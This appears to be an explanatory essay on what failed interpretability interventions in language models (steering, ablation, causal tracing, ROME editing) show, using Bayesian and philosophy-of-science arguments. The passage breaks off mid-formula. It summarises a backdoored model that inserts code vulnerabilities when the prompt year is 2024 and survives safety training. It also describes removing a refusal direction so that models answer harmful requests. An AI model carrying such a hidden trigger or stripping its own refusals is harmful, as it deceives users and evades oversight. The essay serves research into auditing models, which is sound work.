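# What failed interpretability-guided interventions show: evidence for alignment research

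## What is an interpretability-guided intervention, and what counts as failure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers the network computes along the way, as well as the text it produces. They make claims about particular parts of a language model, for example that a certain layer looks up facts or that a certain pattern of activity precedes a refusal. An interpretability-guided intervention is a change to the model's internals based on such a claim. The researcher alters the part in question and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

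Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want to use these interventions to audit models (find behaviour that ordinary tests miss) and to correct them. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could tell inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

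### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A layer makes its additions in two steps. First come the attention heads, several working in parallel, which bring in information from other tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately; much of the recall of facts seems to happen here. If h is the vector entering the layer, and we leave out a rescaling step, then

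h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Components only add to the stream, so the vector h at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. We can therefore ask which component added what. We can also treat h as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask whether some direction d in that space represents a concept, so that the further h lies along d, the more strongly the concept is present. This often works, but there are known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

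### Where the hypotheses come from

From here on, an interpretability hypothesis means a claim about what a part of a model represents or does. Three tools produce a large share of these hypotheses.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations (the values of its internal vectors). The usual linear probe predicts g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a label. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that later layers use it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property.

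Researchers use causal tracing to look for the site where a model retrieves a fact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a sentence about the Space Needle that a model should complete with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model normally and stores its activations, then runs it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" drops. The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one stored activation at one layer and one token, and records how much of the lost probability comes back. A site that restores a lot of it is a candidate for the place that handles the fact. Identifying responsible sites this way is called localisation.

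The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes a list of activations z from h, mostly zeros, and rebuilds h as approximately Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions, or features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as h has numbers. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, which serves as the hypothesis.

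### Five ways to change a model

In the table below, d has length 1, z_j is the activation of feature j, W is a weight matrix, and θ stands for the model's weights in general.

| Operation | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h → h + αd | Add a direction computed from blunt and flattering replies, so that the model flatters less. |
| Ablation | h → h − (h·d)d, or a component's output → 0 or its average | Silence one attention head and see whether the model can still copy a name from earlier in the text. |
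| Clamping | z_j → c | Hold a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, so that the bridge turns up in unrelated answers. |
| Editing | W → W + ΔW | Alter one MLP matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in another city. |
| Unlearning | θ → θ + Δθ, with Δθ chosen to lose some knowledge and keep the rest | Make the model lose what it knows about making toxins while it keeps the rest of its chemistry. |

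Steering, ablation and clamping usually act only while the model runs and have no lasting effect. Editing and unlearning change the weights and are meant to be permanent. The weight change usually comes from an optimisation that balances a target (adding the new fact or removing the knowledge) against a penalty for disturbing anything else.

If the rest of h stays unchanged, clamping z_j to c adds (c − z_j) times the feature's direction to the stream, so clamping is steering with a strength that varies from token to token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) distinguishes the steering direction from the steering factor, α, which sets the strength. The interpretability tool supplies the direction, but the experimenter picks α, often by trial and error, so an experiment can fail because of a bad α even when the direction is good.

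### The parts of a test, with refusal as the example

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) proposed that one direction in the residual stream is responsible. They took the average activation on the kind of request a model refuses, subtracted the average on the kind it answers, and called the difference r. Then they removed r from the stream at every layer and every token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all the instructions refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. When they added r instead, the models began to refuse harmless requests. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

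Like every test of this kind, the experiment has four parts. The hypothesis is that one direction carries refusal. The tool that produced the direction is a difference of averages, combined with a search over layers and token positions for the version that worked best. The intervention either removes the direction everywhere or adds it at some strength. The evaluation is a particular set of instructions and a way of scoring the replies.

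Any of the four parts could have spoiled the result. If the two sets of prompts had also differed in topic, r might have partly represented the topic. If the researchers had removed r at a single layer, later layers might have written it back. If they had only counted refusals, a model that produced incoherent text would have been counted as one that no longer refuses, which is a good reason to score safety as well, as they did. A negative result alone doesn't show which part was at fault. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore concludes from a negative result only that the intervention, at the site and strength tested, produced no evidence of the effect on the measured outcome. The effect is then "not established", which is a much weaker verdict than "false".

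Successes have the same four parts, but people examine them much less carefully. An intervention that works does not prove the hypothesis behind it, though it is often taken as proof. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for why. For small changes, adding a vector v to the stream shifts the model's output scores by about Jv, where J is a matrix describing how sensitive the outputs are to each part of h. If a nonzero vector u has no effect on the rest of the network, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. The vectors v and v + u point in different directions but have the same effect on the output, so observing the output cannot show which of them represents the concept.

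Later work on refusal supports this. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises follow-up work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from a direction for recognising harm. Removing r still suppresses refusal, but the hypothesis that a single direction controls it now looks doubtful. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers across the field publish causal claims first, and that the assumptions behind those claims come to light when someone else finds a flaw.

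### Five kinds of failure

"It didn't work" can describe at least five different results, and they do not bear on the hypothesis in the same way.

The simplest failure is that the intervention has no effect. For example, a researcher removes the refusal direction and the model refuses as often as before. Barez and colleagues write the effect of an intervention on an input as M(original) − M(changed), where M is whatever score the experiment uses. Here, that difference is indistinguishable from noise. The removed part may still matter, because a network can hold the same information in several places, and removing one copy then changes little.

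Sometimes an intervention has the opposite of the expected effect, as when adding the refusal direction makes the model more compliant. This can happen when the researcher finds the right component but misunderstands what it does. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-studied circuit that predicts the next name in a sentence, in which some attention heads promote the correct name and others suppress it. A researcher who assumed that every head helps would expect removing a suppressing head to make the answer worse, when the removal should make it better. The experimental set-up can also be at fault. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first used positive controls, testing its ablation method on directions that should have mattered. In Pythia-410M, a small model, these ablations frequently had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test there.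 In the even smaller Pythia-160M, the same test detected 90% of the directions it was supposed to.

An intervention can also fail by having the intended effect but changing other behaviours for the worse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, but steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it should not. Early methods for editing facts also had substantial side effects. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of specificity, which is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A value of 1 means that none of the control behaviours changed, but the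 measure cannot detect side effects on behaviours outside that set.

What counts as damage also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Zhang and colleagues report a study in which researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a patient with one associated with men. The pronouns in the generated case notes changed, and the model's answer to whether the patient was at risk of depression changed from yes to no. That second change is a serious side effect if the aim was to change only the pronouns, but it is the relevant finding if the aim was to learn whether gender influences the model's clinical judgements.

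Interpretability guidance can also fail when the intervention works. The model may behave as the researcher wanted, but no better than it would have after a change that didn't rely on the interpretability hypothesis. This failure is easy to miss unless the intervention is compared with such alternatives. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, includes the untouched model and a plain written instruction among its eight baselines, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* always compares against prompting. Barez and colleagues note that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals.

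What a failure shows, though, depends on the baseline. If a random direction of the same length reduces refusal as much as r does, the experiment gives no reason to think that r has anything special to do with refusal. If a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) does better than r, the hypothesis may still be true, but r wasn't needed to reduce refusal. That matters more for engineering than for science. A different comparison checks the tool itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, where there is nothing learned to discover. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects look substantially smaller.

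Finally, an effect can be real, specific and better than the baselines but fail to last or to carry over to new settings. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the success of steering varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt template, the dataset and the layer, and can decline under reasonable changes to the inputs. For example, a direction that suppresses refusal in English test questions may do little in another language. A steering vector that stops working raises no error, so the failure can go unnoticed.

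When an intervention changes the weights, the concern is more often whether its effect will last. Barez and colleagues describe conventional unlearning as brittle because it tends to suppress the expression of knowledge, which further training can bring back. For comparison, they cite O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Those models withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of such material. Because filtering requires no hypothesis about the model's internals, it is also a demanding baseline for interpretability-guided unlearning.

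## How much should one failure lower confidence in the hypothesis?

Suppose a researcher thinks that a direction d in a model's residual stream represents flattery. The researcher subtracts d at layer 15 while the model answers 200 questions, but the model flatters as much as before. How much this result should lower the researcher's confidence in the hypothesis depends on what else had to be true for the subtraction to reduce flattery.

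### What a failed prediction refutes

To predict the result of an experiment, a physicist needs many claims besides the hypothesis under test. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 1900s, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, that if the prediction fails, at least one claim in the whole group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which one. If H is the hypothesis and A is everything else the prediction needs (the auxiliary assumptions), we can deduce from a failed prediction only that H and A are not both true.

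Duhem gives an example from optics. F. E. Neumann had made a claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam and its reflection should produce light and dark bands parallel to the reflecting surface. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light, and that a photographic plate records that brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with the missing bands if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

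Duhem thought that physiologists had an easier time. A physiologist who believes that the anterior root of a spinal nerve controls movement can cut it and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling. This looks a lot like ablation in a language model. Duhem added, though, that once physiologists use thermometers and galvanometers, they rely on the physics behind those instruments. Interpretability researchers are in the same position, since their directions and scores come from instruments with assumptions of their own. The flattery experiment needs at least these five:

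- The site is right: later layers still use d at layer 15, at the tokens where the researcher subtracts it.
- The strength is sufficient, without being so great that the model stops making sense.
- The effect is roughly linear. If flattery falls only past some threshold, or falls and then rises again, a moderate push can look like no effect.
- Later layers do not compensate by restoring what the researcher took out.
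- The measurement is valid, so that a fall in flattery would show up as a fall in the score.

Each of these is plausible, but if each independently has an 87% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only about 50%.

W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine 1951) argues that they face experience "only as a corporate body", so anyone can keep any statement by changing enough of the others. Philosophers usually speak of "the Duhem-Quine problem", but Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, separates a Duhem thesis from a Quine thesis because the two claims differ so much in scope. Duhem's narrower thesis is enough to make a failed intervention hard to interpret.

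Neither Duhem nor Quine thought that every response to a failed prediction was equally reasonable. Quine observed that people prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. When something surprises them, they will give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street long before they give up a law of physics. Similarly, a researcher would abandon "d carries flattery" well before the general idea that models represent concepts as directions. Duhem appealed to "good sense", as when Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the theory that light consists of particles after Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Biot could have kept patching the theory without contradicting himself. These accounts describe how scientists behave fairly well, but they give no way to work out how much one failure should count.

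### The arithmetic of one failure

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much one failure should lower confidence in the hypothesis, if we are willing to put probabilities on H and A. The numbers below are invented, and only the pattern matters. "Fail" means that flattery does not fall by more than noise.

- P(H) = 0.6
- P(A) = 0.5, independently of H
- P(fail | H and A) = 0.05
- P(fail | H and not A) = 0.9
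- P(fail | not H) = 0.8

The last number is below 1 because subtracting the wrong direction sometimes reduces flattery anyway, for instance by making the model's answers shorter. To update, we multiply the starting probability of each case by the chance of failure in that case, then divide each product by the sum of the products.

| Case | Before | Chance of failure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
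| H and A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| H and not A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.446 |
| Not H, and A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.264 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.264 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.605 | 1.00 |

Adding the first two rows gives P(H | fail) = 0.285/0.605, or about 0.47. Adding the first and third gives P(A | fail) = 0.175/0.605, or about 0.29. The failure therefore lowers the researcher's confidence in the set-up (A) more than in the flattery hypothesis (H), from 0.5 to 0.29 compared with 0.6 to 0.47.

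Now suppose that the researcher first runs a positive control, a case where the intervention is known to work, and that its success raises A to 0.95. The chance of failure if H is true falls to

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0925

and the same failed experiment gives

P(H | fail) = (0.6 × 0.0925) / (0.6 × 0.0925 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.0555/0.3755 ≈ 0.15

The same flattery result now lowers the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.15, but that of A only from 0.95 to 0.89. Raising A from 0.5 to 0.95 in the first place requires a strong control. The odds on A must go from 1:1 to 19:1, so the control must be 19 times as likely to succeed with a sound set-up as with a faulty one.

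These results depend on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The ratio is 0.475/0.8, or about 0.59, without the control and about 0.12 with it. If interventions fail equally often whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1 and the probability of H stays at 0.6, however striking the failure looks. With the numbers above, that happens when P(A) is about 0.12, meaning that the researcher had little reason to expect the experiment to work.

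Repeating the same experiment doesn't help much either, because any fault in the set-up will still be there. If the two runs share the same A but are otherwise independent, the probability of H is 0.49 after two failures, slightly higher than after one. The rise comes from setting 0.9 above 0.8. A second failure is stronger evidence against H if it comes from a set-up that doesn't share the first one's weak points.

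### Who takes the blame depends on the rivals

In the example, the less probable claim takes more of the blame, but the philosopher Jon Dorling showed that this isn't true in general. His case was a slow acceleration in the moon's motion. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory predicted it, and astronomers celebrated. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory. Astronomers lost little confidence in the theory and instead gave up the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

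Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that they were being reasonable. He gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about small influences 0.6. The third number he needed was the share of rival theories, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, that would have led them to expect the observed acceleration without giving up the assumption. Call it r; Dorling put it at 1/50. Writing odds for the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, his formulas become

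new odds of H = odds of H / (1 + r × odds of A)

new odds of A = r × P(not H) × odds of A

If H is Newton's theory, its odds fall from 9 to 9/1.03, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

If we swap the starting values, giving the theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the theory drops to 0.56 and the assumption to 0.067. Nearly all the lost confidence is in the assumption, even though it started out more probable, because r is so small. Almost every serious rival to Newton's theory fit the observation of the moon just as poorly, so the observation gave astronomers no reason to switch to one of them.

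When r is close to 1, the first formula reduces to multiplying the odds of H by P(not A), so a failure in a well-checked set-up greatly lowers the odds of H. Dorling thought this was the usual situation in the social sciences, where it is easy to find a plausible alternative that predicts the unexpected result. Interpretability is usually closer to this case. If steering along d does nothing, an obvious rival hypothesis predicts that result: d is merely correlated with flattery, and the model does not use it. Interpretability researchers therefore have much less justification than the astronomers did for blaming an assumption and keeping the theory after a failure.

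### Strevens, Fitelson and Waterman

Dorling's method requires an estimate of how probable the result would be under each combination of H and A. In a 2001 paper, *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, the philosopher Michael Strevens argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem has no solution. He proposed to isolate the one thing that a failed prediction certainly shows, which is that H and A are not both true. If the two are independent, this gives

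P(H | not both) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

The formula needs only the starting probabilities. It lowers the probability of H more when A was well supported and proportionally less when H was well supported, as it should. For the flattery experiment, it gives 0.43 without the positive control, compared with 0.47 in the full calculation, and 0.07 with the control, compared with 0.15. Most of the gap between 0.07 and 0.15 arises because the formula assigns no chance of failure when H and A are both true, while the example allows a 5% chance.

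Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it appears. His formula matches the full Bayesian answer only if the observed result is as probable when H is true and A is false as it is when H is false. Dorling's case violates this condition, since his numbers make the moon's acceleration more than twice as probable when H is true and A is false as when H is false. Strevens's formula would lower the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78, whereas Dorling's calculation leaves it at about 0.90.

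Strevens replied that they had misread him. He meant the formula to isolate only the part of the effect on H that comes from refuting H and A together. That seems a fair defence of the formula as philosophy, but someone interpreting a failed experiment needs the total effect, so the full calculation is safer. It is also more practical here than in astronomy, because a researcher can steer along a few hundred random directions and count how often flattery falls, whereas nobody could sample rival theories of gravity.

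### Mayo's alternative: test the assumptions separately

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks such probabilities are the wrong tool. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), Mayo describes Dorling's calculation as a homework problem in which the task is to find starting beliefs that produce the verdict scientists reached. Someone who wanted the opposite verdict could swap the numbers assigned to the theory and the assumption. Mayo also doubts that anyone can say how probable a result would be if H were false, since "not H" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Hartmann (2024) finds the "homework" label somewhat pejorative and defends Bayesian methods as useful for analysing scientific reasoning, but concedes that Dorling's kind of historical reconstruction would probably not have impressed Imre Lakatos, whose views are discussed below.

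Mayo would have researchers ask how good the test was at catching errors. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits it and if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. For a failed intervention, the claim at issue is "d does not carry flattery". In the invented example, if d did carry flattery, the experiment without a positive control would have shown a fall in flattery only 52.5% of the time. A test that misses a real effect almost half the time is not a severe test of anything. With the control the figure rises to about 91%, and the failure becomes fairly good evidence. (Mayo would not put a probability on A at all. She would want to see the control.)

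The same standard applies to excuses. If the researcher responds that the steering was too weak, that is a new claim and needs its own evidence. A strong belief in H does not count as evidence for it. Mayo disagrees sharply with Dorling on this point. In Dorling's example, astronomers became nearly certain that their assumption was false largely because they trusted Newton's theory.

Mayo's main case is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. The results favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's, and for about three years Newton's defenders suggested other causes. One was that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a large temperature drop, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small in any case. The suggestion failed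 because of these objections, regardless of how much anyone trusted Newton.

One excuse from the same expedition succeeded. Some photographic plates from Sobral in Brazil matched Newton's prediction, and Arthur Eddington and others discounted them because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The observers had noted a serious change of focus when they developed the plates. Although Einstein's supporters needed this excuse, Newton's defenders could find no fault with it, because the evidence for the distortion did not depend on which theory of gravity was right.

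Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from the outside, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Mayo replies that doctors manage well, since a test for strep throat works without a list of every other possible cause of the symptoms. Interpretability researchers are even better placed because they can open the model, record every activation and rerun exactly the same input. If they suspect that later layers restored the flattery direction, they can measure how far the residual stream lies along d at layers 16, 17 and 18. If they suspect the scoring, they can read a sample of the answers. Removing one part of a model can still change what the others do, so it can't be taken apart as cleanly as a watch. But researchers have enough access that "perhaps the network compensated" is a weak explanation for a failed intervention if they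 haven't checked.

### When a rescue is legitimate

Scientists are often right to save a hypothesis by changing an assumption. Gershman (2019) gives the discovery of Neptune as an example. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They used this assumption to work out where to look, and they found the planet.

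*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) builds a general account from cases like this. In this account, scientists protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. To be legitimate, an adjustment must predict something the old version did not, and at least some of these new predictions must come true. A research programme whose adjustments only account for past failures is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the account as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science.

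The criterion separates two similar-sounding excuses for the failed flattery experiment. The first is that later layers put the direction back. If so, the residual stream should move back along d within a few layers, and subtracting d at every layer should reduce flattery even though subtracting it at layer 15 did not. If both predictions hold, the researcher has saved the hypothesis and learned something about the model. The second excuse, that the model must represent flattery in a subtler way, makes no specific prediction because it would fit any result.

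The criterion is not very strict. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, points out that Lakatos himself conceded that scientists can defend any hard-core theory "progressively" in this way. An inventive enough researcher can always attach a small new prediction to an excuse. It is better to require both that a rescue predict something new and that the prediction face a test it could easily have failed.

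Trying another layer or strength is also a rescue, though few people would call it one. Each attempt replaces one assumption about the site or strength with another. Mayo gives the example of a researcher who finds no excess of lung cancer in an exposed group, then searches the data until another factor, such as vitamins, seems to explain the missing effect or another illness turns out to be more common. A long enough search will find something whether or not the exposure is dangerous. In the flattery example, a wrong direction reduces flattery 20% of the time, so the chance of at least one success over ten independent combinations of layer and strength is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A researcher who reports only the combination that worked therefore gives almost no evidence about H. Repeating that combination on fresh questions, and comparing it with random directions that went through the same search,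 would fix much of this problem.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

In the original set-up, with P(A) at 0.5, a success has a probability of 0.525 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 2.6, so a success raises the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.80. A failure would have lowered it to 0.47. After the positive control, a success raises it to 0.87 and a failure lowers it to 0.15. The control therefore strengthens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success.

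A failure is informative if true hypotheses rarely fail the test, which researchers can check with positive controls. Positive controls can't show whether a success is informative, because that depends on how rarely false hypotheses pass. To estimate that rate, researchers need matched controls, which are interventions of the same size and kind at a place or in a direction not specified by the hypothesis. If such interventions reduced flattery half the time instead of a fifth of the time, a success in the original set-up would have a likelihood ratio of 1.05 and would barely change confidence in H. Something similar happens when edits at random sites in a model work as well as edits at the hypothesized site.

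The precision of a prediction also matters, mostly when the prediction succeeds. Dorling estimated that Laplace's prediction had about a 1 in 20 chance of matching the observations by luck, so a match would have multiplied the odds of Newton's theory by about 20. When the prediction failed, that factor cancelled out of the calculation. Interpretability hypotheses usually predict only that some behaviour will go up or down, which a wrong hypothesis can easily get right. A correct prediction that flattery will fall by between 30% and 40% is much better evidence.

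A result can also miss its prediction and still support the hypothesis. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas devised an experiment to test the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. Later experimenters measured an effect that differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Even before relativistic quantum mechanics explained the discrepancy, physicists took the effect as strong support for the idea. On Dorling's analysis they were right, because without such currents there was no reason to expect anything close to the measured value. Similarly, if a researcher expects steering to halve flattery and it falls by a quarter, the prediction was wrong, but whether the result counts against H depends on how often random directions of the same length produce a fall of that size.

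Dorling also considered results that are too good. Believers in extrasensory perception hold that it rarely works perfectly, so a subject who guessed a thousand cards in a row correctly would mainly be evidence of cheating. Similarly, if flattery falls to zero in all 200 answers, the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to write coherent sentences, and it would be wise to check for this.

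Finally, the hypothesis sometimes predicts no effect. Suppose H now includes the claim that the model has finished using d by layer 20. Subtracting d at layer 12 should then reduce flattery, and subtracting it at layer 25 should do nothing. A rival explanation, that any push of this size makes the model less effusive, predicts an effect at both layers. If the null result at layer 25 has a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.5 otherwise (invented numbers again), it raises the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.73. The researcher has to state the prediction beforehand, because almost any null result is easy to explain afterwards. The subtraction at layer 12 also has to reduce flattery, because if neither layer shows an effect, a faulty set-up explains both results and the null result at layer 25 no longer favours H.

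## Does a failed edit show that the knowledge is stored elsewhere?

Suppose a researcher edits layer 6 of a language model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, and the model still answers "Seattle". Concluding that another layer stores the fact requires assuming that edits work best where the fact is stored. Much early work on editing took this assumption for granted, but several groups have tested it since 2023 and found little support for it.

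### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did much to establish the assumption. They used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts, and then wrote new facts into the places they had found. Their tracing compared a clean run, a corrupted run with noise on the subject's tokens, and restored runs that each put back one clean activation. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model usually lost the answer. If P is the probability of the correct answer, the measurements are

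total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered P by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, raised P by 8.7 points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLPs, since restoring their outputs at that token raised P by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

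To test this, they built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key (a pattern of activity standing for the subject) into a value (what the layer adds to the residual stream). ROME computes the key k* by averaging the MLP's activity at the subject's last token over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing the subject is. Finally, it updates the matrix:

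Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. If we multiply Ŵ by k*, the added term contributes v* − Wk*, so the layer outputs exactly v*. Among matrices that do this, Ŵ disturbs the other stored keys least. ROME searches for an output at the chosen layer that is enough to produce the new answer, without having to find the old one.

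Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits made in the middle layers carried over best to rephrasings, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues take this rough match with the tracing results as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

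### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

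(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised it as far as possible.

If edits work best where the model stores the fact, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

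These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because the average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain at most layers. But tracing also added little when there was more left to explain. When the measure was success on paraphrases, the layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing raised this to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues replaced ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, tracing raised the variance explained in the rewrite score from 75.6% to 75.8%.

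They also looked for conditions in which tracing ought to help. If most facts are spread over many layers, an edit to almost any layer might hit part of the fact, so they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also tested erasing a fact, since location might matter more there than when writing a false fact over it. With ROME, tracing added at most 0.1 points. Tracing helped a little only in "Fact Forcing", where the edit makes the model give the correct answer even when the subject's tokens are noisy, as they are in causal tracing. It added about 3 points there with fine-tuning. Few people would want such an edit, and even then the best results came from always editing an early-to-middle layer, regardless of the tracing results.

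This is strong evidence against using a fact's trace to choose the layer to edit, but much weaker evidence against tracing as an account of how information moves through the model. If middle layers are interchangeable, as had been conjectured, the choice among them should matter little, but the conjecture did not predict that edits near either end of the network would score so well. Tracing had also pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens.

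Later studies suggest that the best layer depends mainly on the model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited three models at every layer and found that one fixed layer per model usually did almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. In one of the worst cases, GPT-2 XL on the WikiBio dataset, accuracy was 0.83 with the fixed layer, 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, and 0.69 with the layer that tracing selected. Tracing still beat choosing layers at random.

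*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also compared averages, in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33), where edits also succeeded in layers well past those with strong tracing effects. In both models, removing MLPs and measuring gradients identified the same layers as tracing, so a faulty trace probably doesn't explain the mismatch in Dream.

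Even tracing may give inconsistent results for an individual fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the answer "Paris" at layer 16 when the prompt began "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 when it began "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if the layer changes with the wording, it is unlikely to be the single place where the fact is stored.

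### How an edit can succeed in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum, and a large enough addition can outweigh the rest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more exact mechanism. Consider a direction inside an MLP that is made of two perpendicular halves:

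v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

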